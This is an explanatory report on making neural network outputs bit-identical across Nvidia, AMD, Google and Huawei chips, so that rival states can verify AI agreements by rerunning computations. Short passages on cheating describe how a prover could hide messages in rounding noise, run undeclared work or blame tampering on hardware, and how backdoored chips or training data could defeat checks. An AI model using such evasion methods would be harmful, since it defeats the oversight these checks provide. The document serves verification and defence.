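# Bitwise reproducibility of neural network outputs across different chip vendors

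## Why identical outputs from different chips are wanted, and why they are hard to get

Bitwise reproducibility means that the same computation returns exactly the same bits on different hardware. Neural networks do not normally have this property. If the same trained network runs on the same input on an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), an AMD GPU, a Google TPU and a Huawei Ascend processor, the four outputs will usually agree in their leading digits and differ in later ones. Most users never notice, but the differences become a problem when someone wants to use a second run to check the first.

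Suppose two rival states agree to restrict some kinds of AI training or use, and take turns checking each other's compliance. One state, the prover, declares which model its data centre ran, on which inputs, and what outputs it got. The other, the verifier, reruns a random sample of that work on chips it trusts and compares the outputs. Matching bits are strong evidence that the declaration was true for that sample. If the bits differ, the prover may have lied or the two chips may round differently, and the verifier cannot easily tell which.

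### Why the two sides may share no hardware

Both states could avoid the problem by buying the same chip, but for the United States and China, rules on both sides now make that difficult.

The US restrictions began in October 2022, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, extends the requirement to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. Chips rented abroad had supplied an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just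 gave America the edge over China in AI*.

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications to export chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Reuters reports approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Beijing then became the main obstacle. It has restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That month Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Washington never approved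 sales of the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

An American verifier who wanted to use Chinese chips would face a different rule. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warns that merely using Huawei's Ascend chips risks violating US export controls, because Huawei likely developed or produced them in breach of those controls. According to the text in Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), the underlying prohibition covers buying, storing and using such items as well as selling them. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* interprets the guidance as binding non-US persons too, with only a separate waiver able to lift it. A treaty could presumably provide that waiver.

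The split is not complete. A Chinese university on the US trade blacklist bought two H200s in October 2026, according to procurement records in Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. A Chinese verifier could therefore probably find enough H200s for spot checks. But it would then be checking an American claim on an American chip, and a chip from a rival's supply chain might contain a backdoor that makes a false claim look true. Repealing the export rules would not remove that risk.

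### What a rerun has to establish

The main proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements already rely on rerunning computations, though mostly without requiring an exact match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of ways for states to check each other's large-scale AI work, describes partial re-execution, in which trusted chips rerun random segments of training or deployment to test whether the claimed results can be "approximately reproduced". According to the survey, a verifier that distrusts the prover's type of chip can ask the prover to convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware, model the prover's chips at a high level using physical measurements, or emulate them by computing in software what they would return. One expert interviewed for the survey estimated that emulation would take around 10,000 times as much computation as the original work,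 which would limit it to very small samples.

Converting the code looks like the practical option, but if the two chips agree only roughly, it ensures only that a backdoored chip behaves roughly like an honest one. According to the survey, the chip has to behave equivalently if the program is deterministic. For floating-point programs on two different makes of chip, that stronger guarantee requires results that match across the chips as well as being repeatable on each.

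Checks that require outputs to match only approximately leave room for cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a prover who complies only where detection is likely. The setting is an agreement between rival nations, for which the paper cites Baker and colleagues (2025), Harack and colleagues (2025) and Scher and Thiergart (2024). Such a prover could hide messages in outputs by choosing among values that all pass as rounding noise. It could also process undeclared requests alongside the declared ones, or secretly modify the software, and blame the resulting numerical differences on the hardware. Cankaya argues that statistical checks can limit how much information leaks this way but cannot reduce it to zero.

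Reproducibility matters even more in training, because small changes there can have large effects. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model with only a few data points, and that probabilistic checks of a training run could miss it.

Reruns are unnecessary if the prover supplies a short cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly, but generating such a proof still takes far too much work for large models. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. For a network of 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, proving a single forward pass took over a minute. *Verde* proposes instead that several parties run the same job and a referee settle any disagreement, which works only if honest parties with different hardware get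 identical bits.

Some agreements don't need outputs to match exactly. A treaty that only has to catch very large undeclared training runs can tolerate large measurement errors, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* presents this as the natural use for measurements taken from outside the chip. Exact matching is worth the effort when small deviations matter, or when the prover could otherwise dismiss every discrepancy as noise.

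### How a chip stores and rounds a number

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. The standard 32-bit format, FP32, uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent $e$ and 23 for a fraction $f$. For ordinary values these bits stand for

$$(-1)^{s} \times 1.f \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

FP32 has 24 significant bits but stores only 23 of them, because the leading 1 is implied. It can represent only finitely many numbers, and the gap between two neighbours, called the unit in the last place (ULP), doubles at each power of two. When an exact result falls between two neighbours, the chip has to round it. The usual rule picks the nearer neighbour or, in a tie, the one whose last bit is 0.

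Neural networks often use formats shorter than FP32 because they take less memory and chips multiply them faster. BF16 keeps FP32's exponent but cuts the fraction to seven bits. FP8 has two common variants, E4M3, with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and E5M2, with five and two. INT8 holds whole numbers from −128 to 127, and the software keeps a separate scale factor to convert them back to real values. Converting numbers to a coarser format is called quantization.

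| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap just above 1 | Exact for all whole numbers up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 16,777,216 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 256 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| INT8 | none | none | 1 (times the scale) | 127 |

The last column explains why the order of additions matters. Take the FP32 limit, $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$. Above it the gap between neighbours is 2, so $2^{24}+1$ does not exist in FP32. It lies exactly halfway between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24}+2$, and the tie rule sends it down to $2^{24}$. Now add 1 twice, writing $\oplus$ for addition followed by rounding:

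$$(2^{24} \oplus 1) \oplus 1 = 2^{24} \oplus 1 = 2^{24}$$

$$2^{24} \oplus (1 \oplus 1) = 2^{24} \oplus 2 = 2^{24}+2$$

The two results differ by one ULP, although only the grouping of the three inputs changed, because floating-point addition is not associative. The difference can be much larger. Adding 1 to $2^{24}$ a thousand times leaves the total unchanged, but adding the thousand ones together first raises it by 1,000. If the next step subtracts $2^{24}$, a chip that uses the first order gets 0 and a chip that uses the second gets 1,000.

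Three numbers can be grouped for addition in three ways, and eight numbers in 135,135, counting a + b and b + a as the same. One processor may add a list from end to end, while a GPU may split it across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial sums in a pattern that suits its hardware, as Donaghy and colleagues describe. Both methods are valid, but they round at different points, so their results can differ.

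### Where the sums occur in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of similar blocks. Qwen 3 4B, a small model that Cankaya used for testing, has 36 blocks. Running the lists through the whole stack once is called a forward pass.

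Most of the work in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. Each entry of the product of two matrices is a sum,

$$c_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{ik}\, b_{kj}$$

and $K$ commonly runs into the thousands. Every such sum is a reduction, an operation that combines many numbers into one. AI chips have dedicated matrix units for these products (Nvidia calls its version a tensor core), and a program known as a kernel cuts the large matrices into tiles, feeds them to the units and adds up the partial results. The reduction order, meaning the order and grouping of the additions, therefore depends on the kernel as well as the chip.

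Other reductions sit between the matrix multiplications. Many models rescale each token's list $x$ of $n$ numbers with a step called RMSNorm:

$$y_i = g_i \,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $g_i$ is a learned weight and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula contains a sum over the whole list and a reciprocal square root, which is elementwise, meaning the chip applies it to one number at a time. Attention, the step in which each token draws on other tokens, uses a softmax, $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which requires exponentials, another sum and a division. A final matrix multiplication produces the logits, one score for each possible next token.

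Rounding intermediate results to a shorter format hides most small differences between chips and magnifies a few. In a common arrangement, the matrix unit keeps its running sum in FP32, and the kernel rounds the finished sum to BF16 for the next step. Two FP32 sums that are one ULP apart will nearly always round to the same BF16 number. In about one case in 65,536, a rounding boundary lies between them and they end up one BF16 ULP apart, which is 65,536 times the original difference. A layer that handles 10,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each produces about 41 million results. If every one of them began one FP32 ULP apart on two chips, roughly 625 would differ in BF16, and the next layer would mix those differences into many other results. At the end of the pass, a small shift between two nearly equal logits can change which token the model picks.

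### Determinism, batch invariance and bitwise reproducibility

People often use "deterministic" to mean different things when describing a model. In the strict sense, it means that the same computation returns the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. Machine-learning frameworks often have a setting for this. Donaghy and colleagues stress that this falls short of bitwise reproducibility, because a training run can produce identical results each time on one GPU but different results on another GPU model.

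Servers process many users' requests together in a batch. A system is batch invariant if one request's output does not depend on which or how many other requests share the batch. Kernels are often not batch invariant because a different batch size changes the shape of the matrices, so the software divides them into tiles differently, which changes the reduction order.

Cankaya's experiments show a system that is deterministic but has neither of the other two properties. The tests ran vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models, on Nvidia GPUs with no determinism switches. When the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work across GPUs were all fixed, repeated runs returned identical bits, except with certain kernels for integer-quantized models. Separate A100 cards at two cloud companies also returned identical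 bits. Changing the number of requests in the batch generally changed the first request's output, but changing the text of the other requests never did. Switching to a different Nvidia GPU model also changed the output, as did major updates of the kernel libraries, which shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

A verifier can do without batch invariance if the prover records the batch size, a single integer for each forward pass, because the verifier can then repeat the computation with a batch of the same size. The prover can record the chip model just as easily, but that record helps much less if the verifier cannot buy or trust the chip.

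### What IEEE 754 fixes and what it leaves open

Nearly all processors follow IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, at least in their basic operations. It defines formats such as FP32 and requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and fused multiply-add (one instruction that computes $a \times b + c$ and rounds once). Correct rounding means that the chip must return the exact result, rounded to a representable number by the chosen rounding rule. Only one number meets this requirement, so two compliant chips given the same FP32 inputs and rounding rule must return the same bits for each of these operations. Either chip would give the sums shown in the $2^{24}$ example.

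This guarantee covers one operation at a time. It does not specify the order in which a chip should add 4,096 products, and Arun and colleagues note that different hardware may, and often does, use different orders for the same program. It also does not specify whether a compiler should fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which can change the last bit of the result.

The guarantee also excludes most elementwise functions. The standard does not require one fixed result for exponentials, sines and similar functions, so chip makers and software libraries are free to approximate them. Some chips also use shortcuts for operations that the standard does cover. Cankaya found that Nvidia's fast instructions for exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots returned the same answer every time, but that the answer could be up to two ULPs from the correctly rounded one.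 A chip with different lookup tables would not necessarily make the same errors.

Differences between matrix units are the hardest to eliminate. These units accept BF16 and FP8 inputs, formats that IEEE 754 does not define, and they add several products in one step, with internal rounding that the standard does not prescribe. Software can control how matrix instructions are chained together, but it cannot change the order of additions within each one because the manufacturer has fixed that order in hardware.

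## Making each side's own runs repeatable first

Suppose an Nvidia server returns either of two slightly different results for the same input, depending on how busy it is, and an Ascend server does the same. If each result is equally likely on each server, half of all comparisons will fail even if the two chips' arithmetic is identical. Engineers could not distinguish a real difference between the chips from this variation. Each side therefore has to get the same bits from its own machines every time before the two are compared. Any remaining mismatch then comes from a difference between the two vendors' hardware or software.

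A little of the variation on a single machine comes from additions that run in an unpredictable order, but much more comes from deterministic software that changes its reduction order with the server's workload.

### Atomic additions

When a GPU splits a long sum among groups of threads, it then has to combine their partial sums. A simple way is for each group to add its partial sum to one shared memory location using an atomic addition, an instruction that prevents simultaneous updates from overwriting each other. These additions happen in whatever order the groups finish. According to Cankaya, that order depends on which groups are waiting for memory, what is in the cache, and the chip's clock speed and temperature.

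If a run adds three FP32 partial sums of $2^{24}$, 1 and 1 as they arrive, the total depends on their order. It is $2^{24}+2$ if the large one arrives last. In any other order, both ones are lost to rounding and the total is $2^{24}$. Recording the software settings does not make the total repeatable here, because the settings do not determine the order.

Atomic additions, which can make a sum depend on the order in which parallel threads finish, are now rare in a language model's forward pass. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025, Thinking Machines Lab) says that a typical forward pass usually contains "not a single atomic add" (quoted in Willison), although many engineers had blamed varying outputs on threads finishing in random order.

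Cankaya found that repeated runs return identical bits under fixed conditions, which mostly supports this. The tests covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in formats from BF16 down to 4-bit integers, typically on inputs of 10,000 tokens. Cankaya compared the log-probabilities of the next token and, where the software exposed them, the model's internal values. When comparing generated text across conditions, Cankaya fed the same tokens to both runs so that one different token could not change the text that followed.

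The exceptions were all integer-quantized models, whose kernels have to convert the stored integers back to floating-point values (dequantization) during matrix multiplication. Qwen 3 8B gave repeatable results with the AWQ quantization method, but with GPTQ, repeatability depended on the kernel. Results were repeatable with vLLM's Marlin kernel. When Cankaya switched it off, vLLM fell back to the ExLlama kernel, and repeated runs diverged. ExLlama's source code combines partial results with atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only tested model that was not repeatable as supplied, and Cankaya traced that to 4-bit dequantization too.

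Training uses atomic additions more often, particularly in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight. A kernel can avoid them by giving each group of threads its own memory buffer, then adding the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this change for the backward pass of attention.

### How the server's workload changes the sums

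Even without atomic additions, the same request can produce different bits from one hour to the next. An H100 has 132 processors that work in parallel, and kernel libraries divide a computation to keep them all busy. The best division varies with the batch size.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a row's sum can depend on how many other rows are processed with it. A kernel adds the four numbers in each row, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, on a chip with two processors. With only one row, the kernel splits it between the processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four rows, there is enough work to keep both processors busy without splitting any, so each processor adds whole rows from left to right, computing $((a+b)+c)+d$. If $a=2^{24}$ and the other three numbers are 1, FP32 gives $2^{24}+2$ when the row is split and $2^{24}$ when it is not.

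Matrix-multiplication libraries do the same thing on a larger scale. When the output matrix is too small to keep the whole chip busy, they use split-K, which divides the long sum behind each entry among several processors. As a model reads text, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Split-KV, the counterpart of split-K for attention, divides the sum over these stored tokens among processors.

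Servers also vary how they process a single request. A model first reads the prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decode). A server may split a long prompt into chunks to avoid delaying other users. If two prompts begin with the same text, it may reuse the first prompt's KV cache for that text. If memory runs short, it may discard the cache and recompute it later. Each of these choices can change the shape of a computation, and therefore its reduction order.

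Cankaya found that batch size affects output irregularly. During prefill, the main matrix has one row for every token in the batch, so a long prompt already fills the chip and extra requests make little difference. Above about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the first request's output. During decode, the matrix has only one row per request. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical bits, but these matches became rarer as the text grew longer. A short test that compares two such batch sizes would wrongly suggest that the system is batch invariant.

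Some hardware and software changes don't affect the output. Mistral Small 3 gave the same output on one, two or four A100s when its layers were divided among the GPUs, since the GPUs only pass finished results along. Updating Nvidia's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 also made no difference on the A100, but going from 11.8 to 12.1 changed which kernels the library selected and shifted the model's internal values. Version numbers alone don't show which updates matter, so it is safer to keep every version the same between runs.

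### Kernels that ignore the batch size

He's remedy was to write kernels that keep the same reduction order at every batch size. In the four-number example, such a kernel would compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$ however many rows there were. But any fixed order is slow for some workloads. With four rows, the split is unnecessary and the kernel wastes time combining partial sums. A kernel that never split would leave half the chip idle when there was only one row.

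He supplied batch-invariant kernels for RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B returned identical bits in 1,000 repeated runs using these kernels. vLLM and SGLang, another widely used inference program, have since added modes based on the same approach.

Published figures for the slowdown from He's kernels differ widely, probably because they measure different things. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20%, while Hatta gives 61.5% and also describes it as lost throughput. The 20% most likely compares the new matrix-multiplication kernel alone with Nvidia's standard library, cuBLAS. The 61.5% is most likely the extra time needed for a whole generation job, since LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) compares it with an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's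 own deterministic mode. If a job takes 61.5% longer, its throughput falls by 38%, whereas a 61.5% loss of throughput would make the job take 2.6 times as long.

Later measurements vary even more. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels increased the time for one decode step, with a batch of 32 requests, from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, mostly because of slower matrix multiplication. In their worst case, a single matrix multiplication took 36 times as long. Throughput over whole workloads fell by up to 74%. They were presenting a faster alternative, so they had a reason to emphasise the slowdown.

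*DeepSeek-V4* describes the overall overhead of its batch-invariant kernels as minimal but gives no figures. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix-multiplication library, DeepGEMM, and dropped split-K in most places. It then optimised the new kernels and says they match or beat split-K in most major scenarios.

Attention needed a different solution. Without split-KV, each processor handles one sequence at a time, so with 140 sequences on a chip with 132 processors, 124 processors would sit idle while the last eight sequences finished. DeepSeek therefore wrote a second kernel for the leftover sequences. It spreads each one over several processors but adds the numbers in the same order as the first kernel, so the result doesn't change.

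These accounts are compatible if most of the slowdown Zhao and colleagues measured came from poorly optimised kernels. But without DeepSeek's measurements, outsiders cannot tell how much of the slowdown remains.

Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the problem by keeping the batch shape constant. They observe that many ordinary kernels are position invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result in any slot of a batch if the batch size is fixed. Their system, CORUN, runs each prompt's prefill alone and pads every decode batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. This lets it use fast standard kernels for most operations, though it still has to turn off split-KV during decode. The decode step that took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels took 32.6 milliseconds with CORUN.

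### Testing and proving repeatability

Batch size is only one of the things that vary inside a server. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vosti* that the production modes lacked a precise definition of what they were supposed to guarantee, and they supply one. Their definition assumes that the model's weights, the number formats and everything else about the platform that affects values are fixed. The system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random token selection receive the same logits, bit for bit, and the same tokens at every position both have reached, regardless of what other requests were running or what was already in the cache.

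The definition does not require the answers to be right. An engine that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

Qin and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang against this standard on one Nvidia H200, using two small models in BF16. They varied the batch, the prompt chunk size and the reuse of cached text. They also generated an answer token by token, then fed the same text back as a prompt and compared the logits. The table shows how many comparisons matched in every bit. FA3 (FlashAttention 3) and Triton are two implementations of attention.

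| Model | System and attention | Batch (of 296) | Chunk size (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
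| Llama3.1-8B | Vosti, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma3-4B | Vosti, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Three of the four production configurations matched every time on Llama, but all four failed in every category on Gemma. SGLang's documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, describes the program's deterministic mode as fully deterministic and compatible with chunked prompts and cache reuse, but the Gemma results contradict this for the version tested.

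Some of the causes are small. In some Gemma layers, each token attends only to a limited window of earlier tokens. FA3 applies that limit only if the longest sequence in the batch requires it, and applying it changes how FA3 divides the work. One long request can therefore change the result of a short one in the same batch. SGLang's Triton option uses different algorithms for prefill and decode, which explains why only 3 of 384 comparisons matched even on Llama.

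The prefill comparison is especially relevant to verification because a verifier who already has the declared answer would prefer to process it in one parallel pass, which is much faster than regenerating it token by token. With most of the configurations that failed this test, an honest prover would nearly always appear to have cheated.

Qin and colleagues built the inference engine Vosti to meet their definition. It chooses its kernels once, when the model loads, and doesn't change them with the workload. Before reusing cached values, it checks that the earlier text is identical token for token. Across seven Llama and Gemma models, it matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

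No set of tests can cover every combination of requests, so Qin and colleagues also wrote a machine-checked proof in two parts. One part, about 65,000 lines long, shows that scheduling and caching never change the inputs a kernel receives for a given request. It works step by step, showing that if every stored value equals what a fresh computation would have produced, the same is true after the next step. The other part shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order on those inputs, whatever else is in the batch.

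The proof relies on the unproven assumptions that the compiler and the GPU carry out the kernels as written and that the kernels are translated faithfully by the software that prepares them for checking. It also assumes that the numbers entering attention are finite, which Vosti does not check while running. The proof covers only a single GPU and does not extend to mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, which send each token through only some of their weights.

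The guarantee also reduces speed. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but in a simulated session of long conversations it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

### What to settle before comparing vendors

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service of the same name that lets outsiders check an AI output by rerunning it. The service fixes the GPU model, driver and software, allows no floating-point atomic additions, and uses a fixed seed for random choices. Two H100 machines processed 1,000 prompts, and a digital fingerprint of the prompt, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. The company says its matrix-multiplication kernels reach 95–98% of cuBLAS's throughput on that generation of chips. During testing, faulty memory made some results vary until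 the engineers turned on error correction, so not every mismatch comes from rounding.

Taken together, these experiments suggest that each side should fix or record the following before a comparison:

- the exact weights, including their quantized format
- the chip model, with memory error correction on
- the versions of the driver, libraries and inference program, and any custom kernels
- the attention implementation, and confirmation that no kernel uses floating-point atomic additions
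- how the work is divided among chips
- the batch size at every step, and the length and stage of each request if the server mixes prefill with decode
- the boundaries of prompt chunks and any reuse of cached text
- the seed and settings for choosing tokens

Batch-invariant kernels make it unnecessary to record the batch size, but Cankaya points out that they also remove evidence of it from the output, so a prover could add undeclared requests without changing any bits. Two parties with the same hardware might therefore prefer ordinary kernels and a record of every batch size.

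Recording the batch size is less useful when the prover and verifier use different hardware. It works when the verifier's library selects the same kernel as the prover's, but there is no reason to expect that from another vendor's library. For a comparison across vendors, fixing the reduction order looks more promising than recording the conditions that determine it.

None of the guarantees described here extends to another vendor's chip, and most do not extend to a different chip model from the same vendor. When Alves and colleagues compared an A100 with an H100, none of the outputs matched, although the logits differed by only about one part in ten million. Qin and colleagues exclude other hardware from their guarantee, as do Zhao and colleagues. DeepSeek ran its scheme for overlapping computation and communication on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend processors, but reported only the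 speedups, not whether the outputs matched bit for bit. If one vendor's kernel always computed $(a+b)+(c+d)$ and another's always computed $((a+b)+c)+d$, both could pass every test in this section even though their outputs differed.

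## Finding how the vendors' matrix units differ

Two vendors' matrix units can produce different bits even when they receive the same numbers in the same order, because they round differently inside a single instruction. The manufacturers don't publish the details, so researchers have worked them out from the chips' outputs. They now have detailed models of Nvidia's and AMD's units, but the studies behind those models don't cover Google's or Huawei's.

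### What a matrix unit does with one block of products

One matrix instruction multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third, which holds the running sums. Each entry of the output is

$$d = c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\, b_k$$

where $c$ is the running sum so far and $K$ is a small number such as 8 or 16. To add 4,096 products, a kernel issues a chain of these instructions and passes each $d$ on as the next $c$.

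A unit that followed IEEE 754 would round after every addition. According to Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, the circuits for this are relatively expensive, and AI workloads tend to tolerate rounding errors. Most matrix units therefore add several products at once and round the total. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, a study from Microsoft Research, describe how Nvidia's tensor cores do this for most 16-bit and 8-bit inputs:

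1. Multiply each pair $a_k b_k$ exactly.
2. Find the largest exponent among the products and $c$.
3. Shift every term to line up with that exponent, keep a fixed number of fractional bits and drop the rest.
4. Add the shifted terms exactly.
5. Convert the total to FP32 and drop any bits that don't fit.

The unit loses information only in the third and fifth steps, when it drops bits. The addition is exact, so the order of the terms within one block does not affect the result, unlike in ordinary FP32 arithmetic. The result depends on how many bits the unit keeps when it lines up the terms (the window) and on which terms it adds together.

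A wider window would lose less, but it would take more chip area and power. PyTorch's *Some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* explains that the adders need many more bits than the multipliers because they have to line up products of very different sizes.

### A worked example

Suppose the running sum is 1 and four products of $2^{-25}$ arrive. The exact total is $1 + 4 \times 2^{-25} = 1 + 2^{-23}$, which is the next FP32 number after 1. The largest term is 1, so a unit that keeps 24 fractional bits can't keep anything smaller than $2^{-24}$. It drops all four products before the addition and returns 1. A unit that keeps 25 fractional bits retains them and returns $1 + 2^{-23}$. Nvidia's A100 keeps 24 bits and its H100 keeps 25.

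With only three products, the exact total lies three-quarters of the way from 1 to the next FP32 number. The H100 keeps all three products when it aligns them but truncates the total when it converts it to FP32, so it returns 1. AMD's MI300X rounds the total to the nearest FP32 number and returns $1 + 2^{-23}$.

Applying the published models to FP16 inputs gives these results:

| Chip | 1 plus three products of $2^{-25}$ | 1 plus four products of $2^{-25}$ |
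|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100, A100 | $1$ | $1$ |
| Nvidia H100, B200 | $1$ | $1 + 2^{-23}$ |
| AMD MI100, MI250, MI300X | $1 + 2^{-23}$ | $1 + 2^{-23}$ |

A processor that started with 1 and added the products one at a time, rounding each sum to the nearest FP32 number as IEEE 754 requires, would return 1 in both cases.

Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, ran a very similar test on CDNA 3, the generation that includes the MI300X. They added two products of $2^{-25}$ and one of $2^{-24}$ to 1, and the chip returned $1 + 2^{-23}$.

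Disagreements like the one with three products should be common. If the excess bits of a total are close to random, rounding to nearest goes up about half the time, while truncation, which drops the bits, never does. An H100 and an MI300X would then disagree in roughly half of the blocks. Truncation also always moves the total towards zero, so its errors add up over a long sum of positive numbers instead of cancelling. Khattak and colleagues used their models to simulate a method that builds high-precision matrix products from FP16 or BF16 ones. The B200's error was consistently larger than those of the AMD chips and grew with the length of the sums, which they attribute to truncation.

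### Other details that change the bits

The number of products a unit adds at once can matter as much as the window. For example, suppose the first and ninth products in a block of sixteen are $2^{-24}$, the rest are zero and the running sum is 1. The H100 adds all sixteen at once and returns $1 + 2^{-23}$. The A100 adds eight at a time, so it adds the first product to 1, truncates the result to 1, does the same with the ninth and returns 1. If the second small product is in position two instead of nine, the A100 also returns $1 + 2^{-23}$. Both steps happen inside a single A100 instruction, so a programmer cannot merge them.

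The units also differ in when they add the running sum. Nvidia's usually line it up with the products, whereas the MI300X adds the products first and then brings in the running sum. If the running sum is the smaller of the two, the MI300X rounds it down, towards negative infinity. Xie and colleagues give an extreme example:

$$2048 \times 2048 - 2048 \times 2048 - 0.000001$$

The two large products cancel, so the correct answer is $-0.000001$. But the MI300X still lines up the running sum with products of size $2^{22}$, where the smallest value it can keep is 0.25. Rounding $-0.000001$ down to a multiple of 0.25 gives $-0.25$. Units that truncate or round to nearest return 0. AMD appears to have noticed the problem, because the MI300X's FP8 instructions include an extra check that avoids it.

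The factors of a product can change the sum even when the product's value stays the same. Khattak and Mikaitis had a V100 add two products, each equal to $2^{-23}$, to a product of 2.25. The chip returned $2.25 + 2^{-22}$ when 2.25 came from $1.5 \times 1.5$, but 2.25 when it came from $1 \times 2.25$. The matrix unit doesn't normalize products before aligning them, so it stores $1.5 \times 1.5$ with exponent 0 and $1 \times 2.25$ with exponent 1. The higher exponent moves the window of bits it keeps up by one place, and the two small products are lost.

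The window's dependence on the largest term also means that reducing an input can increase the output. If an A100 adds eight products of $2^{-25}$ to a running sum of 1, it drops them all and returns 1. If the running sum is slightly smaller, at $1 - 2^{-24}$, the largest exponent is one lower, so the A100 keeps the products and returns $1 + 2^{-23}$. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, an early study of the V100, T4 and A100, identified this effect in units that add several numbers without putting intermediate results into standard form.

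The units also differ in how they handle very small and very large numbers. AMD's MI210 and MI250 replace subnormals with zero in their 16-bit modes, but the other chips compared here keep them. The MI300X turns any single product of $2^{128}$ or more into infinity, even if the next product would have cancelled it. Nvidia's units give a finite result as long as the total comes back into range.

### Recovering the arithmetic from outside

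Researchers treat the matrix unit as a black box. They choose inputs for which different designs would give different outputs, run a single instruction and see which design matches the result. Xie and colleagues first checked that the unit computes every entry of an output matrix the same way, so they could study one sum at a time.

To find which terms the matrix unit adds together, researchers set one term to a huge number $X$, another to $-X$ and every other term to a tiny value $y$. Any $y$ added while $X$ is present disappears. The $y$ terms added after $X$ and $-X$ cancel are kept, so dividing the output by $y$ gives their number. Repeating this with $X$ and $-X$ in every pair of positions reveals the whole grouping.

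One test measured the window by adding 1, $-1$ and a small number $\epsilon$, halving $\epsilon$ until it vanished from the output. Another tested rounding with positive and negative sums that lay a quarter and three-quarters of the way between two neighbouring representable numbers. Truncation moves all four sums towards zero, rounding down moves them all towards negative infinity, and rounding to nearest moves each to the closer number. Testing a subnormal input shows whether the unit replaces such inputs with zero.

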